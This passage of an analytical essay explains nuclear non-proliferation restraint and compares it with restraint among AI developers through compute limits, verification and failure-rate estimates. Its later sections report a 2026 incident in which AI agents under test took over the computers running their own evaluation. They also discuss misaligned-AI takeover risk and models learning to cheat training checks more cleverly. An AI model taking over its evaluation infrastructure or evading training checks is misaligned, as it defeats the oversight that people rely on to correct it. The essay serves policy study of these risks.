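The number of new programmes has also fallen. Nearly a dozen states started one between 1960 and 1980, and only a couple have done so since, according to *Nicholas Miller*, Brown University's profile of a political scientist who studies the decline. The size of the fall depends on how one dates a start. Iraq, Libya, Iran, North Korea and Syria all began after 1980 if a programme starts with the first secret work on bomb material or design, but Libya and arguably Iraq began in the earlier period if it starts with the first serious interest. The rate dropped by either method, and a good explanation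 of restraint has to account for that drop as well as the low total.

### South Africa's six bombs

South Africa is the only state that has built nuclear weapons and then dismantled them. For *The Rise and Fall of the South African Bomb*, Liberman (2001) interviewed dozens of people who had made the country's nuclear policy, and examined whether security threats, the interests of the nuclear establishment or foreign pressure best explained its decisions.

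South Africa's apartheid government had not joined the NPT. In the early 1970s its scientists were working on "peaceful" nuclear explosives for mining and excavation. This work became a weapons programme after Cuban troops arrived in Angola in 1975, across the border from South African-ruled Namibia. Technicians eventually produced six uranium bombs of the simplest type.

By the end of the 1980s South Africa's bombs had lost much of their purpose. Cuba agreed in December 1988 to withdraw its troops from Angola. F. W. de Klerk became president the following September, closed the bomb programme and began to negotiate an end to apartheid. Liberman dates the dismantling to 1990–91, while Bunk gives 1989, which is closer to the date of the decision. South Africa joined the treaty in July 1991, but de Klerk did not disclose the bombs until March 1993.

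The sequence of events in South Africa partly fits each explanation. The threat grew before the country decided on weapons and shrank before it scrapped them, but the explosives project had begun before Cuban troops arrived in Angola, which suggests that the scientists helped drive the program. De Klerk also wanted to end sanctions, although the main ones concerned apartheid. Many observers suspect that his government did not want to leave a nuclear arsenal to its black successors. Since the threat, the president and the political system all changed within about two years, this case alone can't show which was decisive.

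### Did the treaty do it?

*Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, makes the simplest case for the treaty, which is that no country has produced nuclear weapons while subject to the NPT and its safeguards. On the public evidence this is correct, although North Korea separated its first plutonium while it was a member.

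Treaty members could have a better record than non-members even if the treaty restrained no one, because governments choose whether to join. Those with no interest in a bomb might have joined while those that wanted one stayed out. Thirteen statistical studies had tested the link between membership and proliferation by 2016, according to CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT’s Effect on Nuclear Proliferation*. Six found that members were less likely to seek or get weapons. The other seven found mixed results or no significant relationship.

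Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to deal with this problem in *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (2016). For each country in each year, they estimated from its characteristics how likely it was to have ratified the treaty by then. Next, they paired observations of members and non-members with similar characteristics. Comparing the pairs, they estimated that a non-member had a 6.65% chance of pursuing nuclear weapons in a given year and a member 1.14%. They also found that membership reduced the chance of acquiring the weapons.

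The comparison works only if the measured characteristics capture how much each government wanted a bomb. Fuhrmann and Lupu acknowledge that these characteristics may not, and a government that wants a bomb has good reason to hide that desire. They calculated that a hidden influence would have to be quite large to reverse their result. This makes a reversal less likely but does not rule it out, because the desire for a bomb ought to be the strongest influence of all.

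The data may also be missing some secret programmes, because members that seek a bomb must hide their work from inspectors, while non-members such as India and Pakistan could work more openly. Any such gaps make membership look more effective than it is. Proliferators are also so few that adding or recoding a handful can change a result.

The treaty's effect looks more modest in the histories. Libya, South Korea and Taiwan kept seeking a bomb after they joined. Membership did let inspectors into North Korea's plant, however. The treaty probably does reduce the odds that a state will seek weapons, but by less than the sixfold difference Fuhrmann and Lupu estimate.

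### Threatening sanctions in advance

*The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (Miller 2014) argues that the poor record of sanctions against states that already have a weapons programme is misleading, because it leaves out threats that worked and so never had to be carried out. The governments that end up under sanctions are those that expected them and went ahead anyway, or that had little to lose, so most of the sanctions imposed fail.

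Miller looks at states that never started a weapons program. The United States made its threat of sanctions credible in the late 1970s, when Congress required the government to cut off aid to countries that acquired enrichment or reprocessing technology outside full safeguards. If the threat mattered, it should have restrained countries that relied on American trade, aid or arms, and only after the laws existed.

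The statistics in Miller's doctoral thesis, *Hegemony and nuclear proliferation* (2014), support this. States dependent on the United States have been less likely to pursue nuclear weapons since the policy began, and Miller attributes most of the fall in new programmes to it. He also concludes from case studies of Pakistan and Taiwan that a threat can stop work already under way if the state is dependent and had not expected to be punished.

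The later defectors fit this argument well. Iraq, Libya, Iran, North Korea and Syria all lacked American protection when they did their secret nuclear work after 1980, and most had little trade with the United States to lose. Libya and North Korea were already under sanctions for other reasons, so they had less to fear from new ones.

Two things weaken the argument. The states most dependent on Washington were often those it had promised to defend, so they may have held back because they felt safe. Kissinger used both the threat and the reassurance on South Korea. The threat also depended on Washington's other interests. After the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in December 1979, the United States needed Pakistan's help against it. Harold Brown, the defence secretary, said that Washington still objected to Pakistan's nuclear work but "will now set that aside for the time being". The historian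 Hal Brands quotes the remark in *Article Review Forum 68* (Maddux 2017), a set of scholars' reviews of recent work on proliferation. Pakistan built its bomb over the following decade and tested it in 1998.

### American guarantees and superpower cooperation

The historian Francis Gavin gives the United States even more credit. In *Strategies of Inhibition* (2015), he argues that stopping the spread of nuclear weapons has been a central aim of American strategy since 1945, alongside containing communism and promoting open markets. He groups the methods into legal ones such as treaties, coercive ones such as sanctions, and assurances such as alliances. In his account, Washington kept nuclear weapons from friends as well as enemies, mainly to preserve its own freedom of action.

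Gavin's archival evidence shows convincingly that American officials cared about the problem and acted on it, but it is less clear how much they achieved. Julia Macdonald, another reviewer in Maddux's forum, notes that Gavin's list of methods is so broad that one wonders which American policies fall outside it. Brands asks how much of the restraint shown by front-line allies such as West Germany and South Korea was due to the guarantees themselves, and how much to the American troops stationed there. The distinction matters because a president can withdraw troops without cancelling a treaty, as happened in South Korea under Park Chung-hee.

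When the United States failed to stop Israel, South Africa and Pakistan from building nuclear weapons, it still pressed them to keep the weapons secret and not to test, according to Or Rabinowitz and Nicholas Miller. This did not enforce the treaty's rule, since the number of nuclear states was already rising, but it made it easier for neighbours not to build weapons in response.

Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, in *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* (2015), use a mathematical model of bargaining to explain why the United States and the Soviet Union both enforced the treaty. Each bore the burden of disciplining its own allies and feared that the other would exploit its restraint by letting an ally go nuclear. They could deal with both problems by acting together, with each policing its own side. This was feasible only if most states complied willingly, leaving few to coerce.

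In Coe and Vaynman's model, the superpowers became willing to accept this burden after France and China acquired nuclear weapons and became difficult allies. They test the idea with data on how the superpowers reacted when states refused to join the treaty or broke it, and conclude that the regime substantially reduced proliferation. Events outside the model also fit it. The Soviet Union required Libya and North Korea to join the treaty before it would supply them with reactors. In August 1977 a Soviet satellite found a nuclear test site that South Africa was preparing in the Kalahari desert. Moscow told Washington, and Western governments pressed South Africa not to use the site.

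The historian Leopoldo Nuti, writing in the same forum, agrees that the United States and the Soviet Union cooperated to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. But he doubts Coe and Vaynman's explanation, that each had troublesome allies to control and could control them. In the late 1950s Washington had been sharing control of nuclear weapons with its European allies, which made a NATO arsenal look more likely. It changed course, he argues, because Soviet missiles could by then reach American cities, so an ally's bomb might drag the United States into a nuclear war. The Soviet leaders worried mostly about West Germany, not China. The disagreement affects whether we should expect the cooperation to last. If Nuti is right, the two governments cooperated because each could destroy the other, which is still true. Coe and Vaynman's explanation would hold only while both governments have such allies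 and can control them.

### Programmes that failed, and parts that never arrived

Some governments wanted a bomb but failed to make one. *Achieving Nuclear Ambitions* (2012), by the political scientist Jacques Hymans, compares the programmes that states launched before and after 1970. All seven of the earlier programmes produced a bomb, after about seven years on average. Only three of ten later ones succeeded, and they took about 17 years.

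Hymans blames bad management for failed weapons programmes. In countries with an established civil service, he argues, political leaders set a goal and largely leave the scientists to work towards it. Rulers who govern through personal loyalty interfere, set impossible deadlines, pit teams against one another and punish failure, so the scientists hide problems to protect themselves. Saddam Hussein imprisoned his best nuclear physicist and later put him in charge. Libya had money and a supplier but could not assemble the equipment it bought.

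North Korea does not fit Hymans's theory well. Its rulers govern about as personally as any in the world, yet they have built dozens of warheads. The later programmes also had to work in secret and get past export controls, as the earlier ones had not, and Israeli aircraft bombed two of them. Any of these could have slowed even a well-run project. The theory also covers only the states that launched a programme and failed, at most seven by Bleek's count. It does little to explain why countries with good engineers and competent ministries never began.

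The main exporters began to agree on common rules for nuclear sales in 1975, after India had used plutonium from a Canadian reactor in its nuclear test. Later research suggests they had reason to. Matthew Kroenig's *Importing the Bomb* (2009) found that states which received help with enrichment or reprocessing were more likely to acquire nuclear weapons. Matthew Fuhrmann's *Spreading Temptation* (2009) found that even ordinary civilian nuclear cooperation made a state more likely to start a weapons programme. The second finding is a problem for the treaty, because Article IV encourages such cooperation.

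Supply controls certainly slowed Libya, and they would probably have stopped Syria if North Korea had not ignored them. But they cannot explain the restraint of states that already have what they need. Japan, for example, keeps more than eight tonnes of separated plutonium at home, which is over a thousand significant quantities.

### States that saw no use for a bomb

Admiral Maximiano da Fonseca, Brazil's navy minister from 1979 to 1984, thought a Brazilian bomb would be stupid because the country faced no threats. *Nuclear Politics* (Debs and Monteiro 2016) opens with his remark and argues that a state builds nuclear weapons only when it is both willing and able. A state is willing if it faces a serious threat that no reliable ally will deal with, and able if it is strong enough, or well enough protected, to deter its enemies from attacking before the bomb is ready. Weak states without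 allies may want a bomb most, but they are also the easiest to attack before they have one.

Lack of need explains many cases that the other theories barely address. Bleek found no evidence that about 160 of some 190 states ever explored a weapons programme. Most had no enemy against which a nuclear weapon would help. Most of the capable states are stable democracies with civilian nuclear industries that have chosen to keep their commitments, specialists told RFE/RL, the American-funded broadcaster. Sweden, for example, studied a bomb for two decades as a neutral country facing the Soviet Union, then gave up the idea in the late 1960s, when its military preferred to spend the money on conventional forces.

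Need is difficult to measure independently, however, and it is easy to assume that any country without a bomb did not need one. A country with little need for a bomb may still pursue nuclear technology. Fonseca's own navy was running a secret enrichment programme while he was minister. Brazil wanted the technology for submarines and prestige, and its rivalry with Argentina gave each country a reason to suspect the other. Both countries came under civilian government in the 1980s, opened their plants to each other and in 1991 set up a joint inspection agency. Brazil had always had little use for a bomb, but its government and its trust in Argentina had changed.

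A state may also feel safe because another has promised to defend it. Germany would have a much stronger reason to want nuclear weapons if it were outside NATO. These explanations overlap, so none can be given a fixed share of the credit. Low demand explains most of the states that never tried to build the bomb. For the smaller number that had both an enemy and the means, the most convincing explanations are American protection and the fear of losing it, and the treaty made it easier for Washington to insist that they not build nuclear weapons.

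### Why North Korea's exit set off no chain

Twenty years after North Korea's first nuclear test, in October 2006, neither Japan nor South Korea has a bomb or a known programme to make one. Many people had expected North Korea's bomb to start an arms race. In March 2003 Vice-President Dick Cheney said that it might force Japan to reconsider its position, and the next year a panel advising the UN Secretary-General warned of "a cascade of proliferation". ElBaradei gave his warning about 20 or 30 more states a week after the test.

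Japan looked the most likely to respond to North Korea's 2006 test by building its own bomb. It had the plutonium, the engineers and a space programme, and North Korean missiles had been flying over or towards it since 1998. Some senior politicians called for a debate after the test, but the prime minister, Shinzo Abe, said Japan would keep its principles of not making, owning or admitting nuclear weapons. Condoleezza Rice, the American secretary of state, flew to Tokyo within ten days and repeated that the United States would defend Japan by every means it had. In December 2025 the Japanese press quoted an unnamed official in the prime minister's office saying Japan ought to have nuclear weapons, and the government answered that its policy had not changed.

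In January 2023 President Yoon Suk Yeol said that South Korea could build its own nuclear weapons if the threat from North Korea grew. That April he recommitted the country to the NPT in the Washington Declaration, and his successor has also ruled out building a bomb.

In the Middle East, the fear is that an Iranian bomb would lead other states to build their own. Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman, who runs Saudi Arabia, told CBS in 2018 that if Iran developed a bomb his country would follow as soon as possible, and he said much the same in 2023. This conditional threat puts pressure on Washington as well as Tehran. The kingdom has no power reactors and no known enrichment plant, so it could not build a bomb quickly by itself. In September 2025 it signed a defence pact with nuclear-armed Pakistan, whose defence minister first suggested that the pact covered nuclear weapons, then said they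 were not under discussion. In November, Saudi Arabia and the United States announced that they had finished negotiating a civilian nuclear cooperation agreement.

One reason Japan and South Korea did not build the bomb after North Korea did is that North Korea's weapons did not create a new kind of danger. Japan had lived within range of Soviet and Chinese missiles for decades and had relied on the United States for protection throughout. Building a bomb would have risked that protection, as well as the imported fuel that Japanese and South Korean reactors burn, to counter a threat the alliance already covered. North Korea's poverty and isolation also made its exit from the treaty an unattractive example.

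Earlier cases suggest that a rival's bomb can lead a state to build its own when it has no dependable protector. China's first test, in 1964, pushed both India and Taiwan to start work on a bomb. India asked the great powers for a security guarantee, did not get a satisfactory one, and exploded a device in 1974. Pakistan, which had no dependable protector against India, then built its own bomb. Taiwan had a protector, the United States, that could make it stop. Two countries are a small sample, but the contrast between India and Taiwan fits the Asian record after 2003.

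Proliferation chains are also slow. India's test came ten years after China's, and Pakistan's came 24 years after India's. Twenty years without a South Korean or Japanese bomb are therefore good evidence against the sudden cascade that people feared in 2006, but much weaker evidence that North Korea's bomb will never lead to another.

### The conditions that are weakening

American guarantees work only while allies believe in them, and several now have doubts. Donald Trump's conduct as president has made European governments wonder how far they can rely on NATO. According to Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026), France has offered to discuss how its nuclear weapons might protect its neighbours and has announced an expansion of its arsenal. A French guarantee could reassure Germany or Poland, though France has far fewer weapons than the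 United States and hardly any troops stationed with its neighbours. South Korea and Japan have no obvious substitute for the American guarantee.

Cooperation among the great powers has deteriorated further. At the 1985 review conference, the United States and the Soviet Union worked together to help the treaty's members agree on a final document, although their arsenals were near their Cold War height and Israel had bombed an inspected reactor four years earlier. Chatham House contrasts this with the failed 2026 conference, where Russia tried to delete the passage on North Korea's weapons. *Cracks in the Foundation of the NPT* (Kimball, 2026) adds that no nuclear-armed states are negotiating limits on their weapons. The last treaty limiting the American and Russian arsenals expired in February 2026, leaving them without agreed limits for the first time since 1972.

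In Coe and Vaynman's model, each side restrains its allies because the other does the same. Russia and China still have strong reasons to oppose a South Korean, Japanese or German bomb, but they have become unwilling to discipline their own partners, as Russia's protection of North Korea shows. The United States may eventually ask why it should keep restraining South Korea when Russia no longer restrains North Korea.

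The effectiveness of threatened sanctions also depends on American politics. A government will give up a weapons option in exchange for relief only if it expects the relief to last, and Trump's exit from the Iran deal in 2018 suggested that it might not. A contributor to an H-Diplo/ISSF roundtable on Miller's later book asks whether the American policy can survive a Congress and presidency divided along party lines. Miller (2019) recommends that Washington deliver relief promptly and stop tying it to unrelated policies. Since then, few governments offered such a trade have seen much of either change. The threat has also become somewhat weaker against rich allies. In 1975 Washington could put pressure on South Korea through a loan for a single reactor. South Korea now builds and exports reactors, though it still needs foreign uranium.

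Other restraints should last longer. The expiry of New START does not make Brazil, still-neutral states such as Ireland and Austria, or most of Africa and South-East Asia any more likely to need a bomb. Building one will also remain slow and expensive for governments without the engineers. Many of these countries are angry that the five nuclear-weapon states have not disarmed, but they are more likely to show it by declining to punish the next state that violates the treaty than by building weapons themselves. The abstentions on the IAEA's Board may already reflect this.

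Fewer states have held back mainly because the United States protects them. The clearest cases are South Korea, Japan, Taiwan and Germany, some of which are among the countries best able to build a bomb.

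## What the nuclear record suggests about restraint among many AI developers

Dozens of states could have built a nuclear bomb, but few tried. Some researchers doubt that the developers of artificial intelligence (AI) would show the same restraint. They fear that people might be unable to stop a very capable system that is misaligned, meaning that it pursues aims its makers did not intend. Several developers may be able to build such a system. These researchers argue that if each developer has some chance of releasing one in any given year, one of them eventually will.

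Suppose that each of N developers has the same yearly chance p of releasing such a system, and that the chances are independent. The chance that at least one does so within T years is

1 − (1 − p)^(N × T)

If p stays the same, this probability rises towards certainty over time, however small p is. If the risk falls fast enough, the total stays low. For example, if the combined risk from all developers were 5% in the first year and halved every year, the total would never reach 10%. The argument therefore depends on how far restraint can lower the yearly risk and how long restraint has to last.

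The NPT's 56-year record provides some evidence on both points. But governments that sought a bomb in breach of the treaty did so on purpose, whereas a developer might release a misaligned system by mistake, without breaking any agreement.

### Uranium, chips and copied files

Nuclear inspectors can weigh uranium and plutonium. The nearest equivalent in AI is computing power, because developers train leading models on thousands of specialised chips that few factories can make. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute base a draft treaty on this in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). They want to halt progress towards superintelligence, AI that is much more capable than people at every mental task.

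Their draft would ban anyone from training a model with more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. Training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring. Outside monitored sites, nobody could keep more computing power than that of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. This limit resembles the IAEA's significant quantity. An H100 running at half its top speed performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second, so 16 of them would take about a week to reach the lower threshold and two years to reach the upper one.

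Physics fixes how much uranium a bomb needs, but the computing power needed for a given AI capability keeps falling. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut this requirement by two-thirds each year. At that rate, in just over four years a developer could do with 10²² operations what takes 10²⁴ today, and nobody would be monitoring the work. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a similar worldwide limit and suggests that an expert panel keep revising the threshold.

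Lowering the threshold helps only if monitors notice the improvements. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) points out that developers could keep advancing through better data and algorithms if governments controlled only computing power. Scher and colleagues would therefore restrict some research as well. They think this is feasible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills, and governments could check on them through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence. But Iraq employed 7,000 scientists on its secret programme, and inspectors who visited its main research site twice a year did not discover the programme. Research on algorithms also resembles warhead design, which the IAEA is poorly placed to check because such work need not involve nuclear material.

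Training an AI model produces a file of numbers, called weights, that hold what the model has learned. Anyone who copies the weights has the whole model and, unlike someone who steals a bomb, can make more copies. A trillion weights stored at one byte each would fit on a portable drive. Anyone can already download the weights of DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B. Scher and colleagues estimate that training them took four to five times as much computing as the draft treaty would allow for a new model. Running a copied model still takes chips, but far fewer than training it. Scher and colleagues therefore want to stop before anyone trains a dangerous system, because afterwards governments would also have to control who ran it.

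### Time, firms and leaders

Nuclear programmes left other governments time to act. The median secret programme stayed hidden for nine years, but most had not yet produced a bomb when they were discovered, because enrichment and reprocessing plants take years to build and run.

AI developers are much closer together. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, puts the American lead over China at around seven months and notes that one developer finished a data centre for advanced AI in about four months. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If only the two countries paused, the next competitor might take a couple of years to catch up. They also concede that breakout could be quick, because their draft would let countries keep their chips. A government that decided to cheat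 would already have most of what it needed, as Iran did once it held uranium enriched to 60%. If governments instead dismantled the chips and the factories that make them, rebuilding might take a decade or more.

The NPT binds governments, but the leading AI developers are mostly companies. This could make an agreement harder to keep, since new firms can appear at any time and staff can carry ideas between them. Khan's network showed how private sellers can get around a treaty between states. But governments can license, inspect or close companies on their own territory, powers they lack over one another. Most of the leading work takes place in the United States and China, so two governments could regulate most developers without needing each one's agreement.

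Their influence over other countries would come largely from chips, as American influence over China already does. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said in November 2026 that the H200, a second-tier Nvidia chip, was still the most advanced one China could buy under licence, and that Chinese firms were ordering few of them while the country tried to build its own (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). In the nuclear cases, threats of sanctions worked best on states that depended on American trade or protection. The closer China comes to making its own advanced chips, the less it has to fear from losing Nvidia's.

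Restraint would also mean giving up more with AI than it did with nuclear weapons. Most governments gave up little when they renounced the bomb, because they had no enemy it would have helped against, and the treaty offered them help with nuclear energy in return. Under a limit on AI, companies would have to stop improving the product they sell, and governments would have to forgo economic growth and perhaps military advantage. Scher and colleagues admit that their treaty would sacrifice useful technology and the American lead, though people could still use existing models and develop narrow applications such as self-driving cars.

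How much a government thinks it gives up by forgoing an AI system depends on whether it believes the system is dangerous. A government convinced that the next system would kill everyone, including its own citizens, would want it even less than Brazil's navy minister wanted a bomb. Finke assumes that governments willing to sign an agreement would fear AI about as much as they feared nuclear war in the 1960s. If they did, low demand could restrain them, as it restrained most NPT members. Few governments now act as if they believe AI is that dangerous.

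The most awkward difference is that the NPT let five states keep their weapons while others agreed to abstain, but an AI agreement that exempted the leaders would exempt the developers most likely to build a dangerous system first. Treaties that limited the strongest powers are a closer precedent, and Finke reviews several. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 capped the size of warships, the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 restricted American and Soviet missile defences, and the START treaties limited the two countries' nuclear arsenals. These agreements show that leaders will sometimes accept limits, but may later abandon them. Japan gave notice that it was leaving the naval treaty, the United States left the missile-defence treaty in 2002, and Russia stopped admitting inspectors under New START years before it expired.

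### What researchers claim from the comparison

Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, gives the most encouraging account. He compared how governments have checked compliance with non-proliferation treaties, American and Soviet (later Russian) arms limits, and test bans. For each kind of agreement, the strongest widely used verification system has had no known major failure, while weaker earlier systems missed some serious violations. Baker concludes that, with enough preparation, checking AI chips would be no harder than the nuclear verification governments have already carried out.

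The preparation Baker has in mind is substantial. Engineers would have to find affordable ways for inspectors to check how a company uses its chips without exposing its secrets. Governments would also need to set up a limited inspection system early, with legal powers that they could expand quickly. He notes that every strong nuclear inspection system grew out of a weaker one. Baker roughly estimates that inspections would then cost about as much as nuclear safeguards, or less.

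The strongest non-proliferation system is safeguards with an Additional Protocol, and no known violator had a protocol in force at the time of its breach. This perfect record is weaker evidence of reliability than it seems, because it may partly reflect cheats staying out of the system. Detection also did not stop North Korea, even though inspectors exposed its first false declaration within months. Baker says that he covers only verification and that governments currently seem less willing to pay for it in AI than in nuclear non-proliferation.

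In *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024), Wasil, Barnett and colleagues examine five international security arrangements and a case of suspected or proven non-compliance under each. They cover the IAEA, the START treaties, the bodies that deal with chemical and biological weapons, and the Wassenaar Arrangement on exports of arms and sensitive technology. They conclude that an AI agreement would probably need strong verification. Their best evidence is the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no formal inspections. The Soviet Union ran a secret biological weapons programme until defectors exposed it.

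The Biological Weapons Convention may be a better guide to restrictions on AI research than the NPT, because biologists can do banned work in laboratories that look like any other. The United States rejected one proposal for checking compliance because it might have exposed confidential business information, and AI companies would have the same worry about their model weights. But inspections don't guarantee compliance. Syria used chemical weapons after joining the treaty that bans them, and Russia ended inspections under New START.

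Wasil and colleagues also found that agreements tend to give capable states extra power while offering benefits to the others. On the IAEA's Board, for example, 13 of the 35 seats go to states with advanced nuclear technology. Scher and colleagues go further by giving control of their treaty to a council that would at first consist of only the United States and China. The council could act quickly, but other countries would have to accept limits set by the two governments with the most to gain from them. NPT members have made the same complaint about the five nuclear-weapon states for decades.

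Many critics reject the comparison altogether. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025), a review of 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, summarises their objections. They argue that nuclear weapons are a narrow military technology, while AI has uses throughout the economy. They also argue that software is harder to detect than a reactor, private firms lead AI development, experts disagree about the dangers, and nobody can predict AI's course.

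Hatz replies that nuclear history can be useful even where AI is different, because it can help people think about rivalry, avoid approaches that are unlikely to work, and discuss ambitious proposals. For example, Boudreaux and colleagues, whose work she reviews, use nuclear history to explain why an AI treaty is unlikely soon. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international body would have controlled all dangerous nuclear work. The Soviet Union rejected it as an attempt to preserve American dominance. Boudreaux and colleagues argue that the NPT became possible only when each superpower was vulnerable to the other and both gained from stopping other countries from getting nuclear weapons. They see no comparable understanding about AI yet.

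This reply is a good defence of studying nuclear history, but it does not justify applying nuclear defection rates to AI. Those rates carry over only if the two situations share the conditions that produced them.

### Who would enforce an agreement

Once the members of an AI agreement had caught a cheat, they would face the same problem as the Security Council, which is how to respond. Scher and colleagues would start with diplomacy and sanctions but leave room for governments to disrupt a dangerous project by other means. Hatz describes a proposal by Hendrycks and colleagues, who hope that rival powers would deter each other by threatening to attack the infrastructure of anyone who tried to dominate through superintelligence.

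The strikes on reactors in Iraq and Syria suggest that such attacks work best against states that cannot rebuild without foreign help. The United States and China have engineers, money and many data centres, so they resemble Iraq more than Syria. They also have nuclear weapons, which would make an attack on either much more dangerous than Israel's raids.

In *Agreement not to defect (alone) can mitigate loss of control risks* (2026), Manheim suggests that governments and companies publicly agree to punish any defector by more than it gained. He thinks this would also show a future superintelligence how to remedy the defection that created it. A developer that expected to control its system might take the threat seriously, but the threat would not stop a developer from releasing a misaligned system by mistake. It also depends on whether the future system would carry out the punishment.

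### Twenty developers over twenty years

A rough calculation shows what nuclear rates would imply if they did apply to AI. The NPT has averaged about 150 members over 56 years, or some 8,400 member-years. In that time one member, North Korea, left and built a bomb.

Most treaty members could not have built a bomb, so their restraint is weak evidence about AI developers who could build a dangerous system. ElBaradei's estimate that 35 to 40 states could build a bomb gives about 2,000 capable-state-years. Defections can also be counted by breaches instead of bombs, and the IAEA's Board has found five members in non-compliance.

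Suppose 20 developers could each build a dangerous system over the next 20 years, for a total of 400 developer-years. Multiplying 400 by each past rate gives an expected number of events, x, and the chance of at least one event is 1 − e^(−x).

| Nuclear rate | Expected events in 400 developer-years | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| One bomb per 8,400 member-years | 0.05 | About 5% |
| One bomb per 2,000 capable-state-years | 0.2 | About 18% |
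| Five breaches per 2,000 capable-state-years | 1 | About 63% |

Much of the spread in the estimates comes from what counts as a failure. A failure is more likely than not if any breach of an agreement counts, but the chance is less than one in five if only a finished weapon does.

These rates are uncertain even for nuclear weapons, because they rest on a single event. By a standard statistical method, the 5% could be anywhere from 0.1% to 23%, and the 18% anywhere from below 1% to 67%. The figure for breaches includes Libya and Syria among the five, but neither could have built a bomb without foreign help, so they probably do not belong among the 35 to 40 capable states. Other breaches may remain undiscovered.

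There are stronger reasons not to apply these rates to AI. A government has to want a bomb and work towards it for years, but a developer could release a misaligned system while trying to make a safe one. A developer may also release several models in a year, and any of them could be misaligned. The nuclear rates come from a time when most states had little use for the weapon, some of the others relied on a protector that could stop them from building it, and bomb material was scarce. AI developers have strong reasons to build better systems and face fewer obstacles.

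The risks of failure are also correlated. Khan's network supplied three of the states that broke the treaty, and AI developers learn from one another's methods. If they all train their models similarly, the models may share the same flaw. For a given average risk, this correlation makes it less likely that at least one developer fails, but more likely that several fail at once.

Using other guesses in place of the nuclear rates changes the result greatly. If each developer had a 1% chance a year of releasing a dangerous system, the chance of at least one release in 400 developer-years would be 98%. To keep the total at 1%, each developer's yearly chance would have to be about one in 40,000, just over a fifth of the lowest nuclear rate in the table. Nobody has measured the real rate, and there is no record to measure it from until a dangerous release has happened.

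Reducing the number of developers or the years of exposure would help as much as making each developer more careful. At the highest nuclear rate, five developers over five years would have about a 6% chance of at least one failure, compared with 63% for 20 developers over 20 years. Nuclear supply controls worked this way, by limiting how many states could make bomb material. Five years might also be enough for researchers to make AI systems safer, though Scher and colleagues think a halt may need to last decades.

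### Failures that leave time to recover

Governments could recover from a defection from the NPT. North Korea's bomb made the world more dangerous, but in the twenty years since, none of its neighbours has built one and nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war. The IAEA's failure to detect Iraq's weapons programme led to the Additional Protocol. A treaty can still be a success even if one member builds a bomb during its first 56 years, as long as members can learn from the failure.

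Scher and colleagues think humanity could probably survive most harms from AI too, including mass unemployment, large cyberattacks and even engineered diseases. They argue that it could not recover from a misaligned superintelligence that took power permanently. Governments could not repair the rules at a later conference, so the relevant risk is the chance of a first failure, and even 5% over twenty years would be alarming. Scher and colleagues consider a 10% chance of human extinction unacceptable and point out that regulators in other industries act on far smaller risks.

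The first release of a misaligned system would not necessarily be irreversible. The system might be too weak to take over, or its makers might notice the problem and shut it down. A 2026 incident gives some evidence for both sides. AI agents that OpenAI was testing took over the group of computers running their own evaluation, in what became known as the Hugging Face hack. Christiano (2026), a former head of safety at the US government's main AI agency who now sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, argues in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* that the incident followed almost the same course as an attempted AI takeover would. However, the agents did not aim to take over completely or treat people as obstacles to overcome.

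Those who expect gradual progress can argue that the world survived this incident and that developers can learn from it, as inspectors learned from Iraq. Christiano is less hopeful, because training that penalises cheating sometimes teaches models to cheat more cleverly. He thinks the chance of a takeover would be roughly 50% if developers built AI as fast and as easily as they could. His estimate covers the whole course of development, not a single year, so it cannot go into the formula. Still, it is a well-informed estimate, and it is far above the 5% that comes from counting bombs.

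Scher and colleagues argue against relying on better defences instead of restraint, which some people favour, because some attacks, such as those with biological weapons, may be cheap to carry out and very hard to stop. Even where defenders could eventually secure their systems, attackers might get powerful AI first. States that faced a nuclear-armed North Korea could at least rely on deterrence, because its rulers wanted to survive and had a country to lose. Nobody knows whether a misaligned AI system would have anything comparable to lose.

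### What each side can infer

People who expect a dangerous release can find some support in the nuclear record. Four states besides North Korea committed breaches serious enough for a formal finding, despite inspectors, sanctions and two superpowers that often worked together to enforce the treaty. Of the seven secret programmes compared earlier, inspectors were the first to expose only one. There would be less time to detect cheating on an AI agreement, and the incentives to cheat would be greater. On this reading, the rates of nuclear defection are probably lower than those to expect among AI developers.

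The nuclear record does not support the claim that some AI developer is certain to release a dangerous system eventually. Kennedy's 1963 forecast of 15 or 20 nuclear-armed countries proved far too high, partly because governments negotiated treaties, guaranteed the security of allies and threatened others. Anyone who calls a release certain is assuming that nobody will lower the odds enough, which is the point in dispute.

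The belief that somebody will do it anyway can raise the risk. Scher and colleagues report that Elon Musk has indicated that he joined the race towards superintelligence because he believed it would happen even without him. If every developer reasons this way, none will hold back, even if all would prefer a slower pace. Kennedy instead used his forecast to argue for a test ban.

Dozens of states that could have built a bomb never did, which is good evidence that being able to build something dangerous does not lead every actor to build it. But South Korea and Taiwan stopped because their protector, the United States, caught them and could withhold something they needed, and nobody has that power over the United States or China. Most other capable states saw little use for a bomb. To expect the same restraint from AI developers, a sceptic of the argument would need to explain why developers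 would lose interest in more capable systems or who could make them stop.

### AI agreements in late 2026

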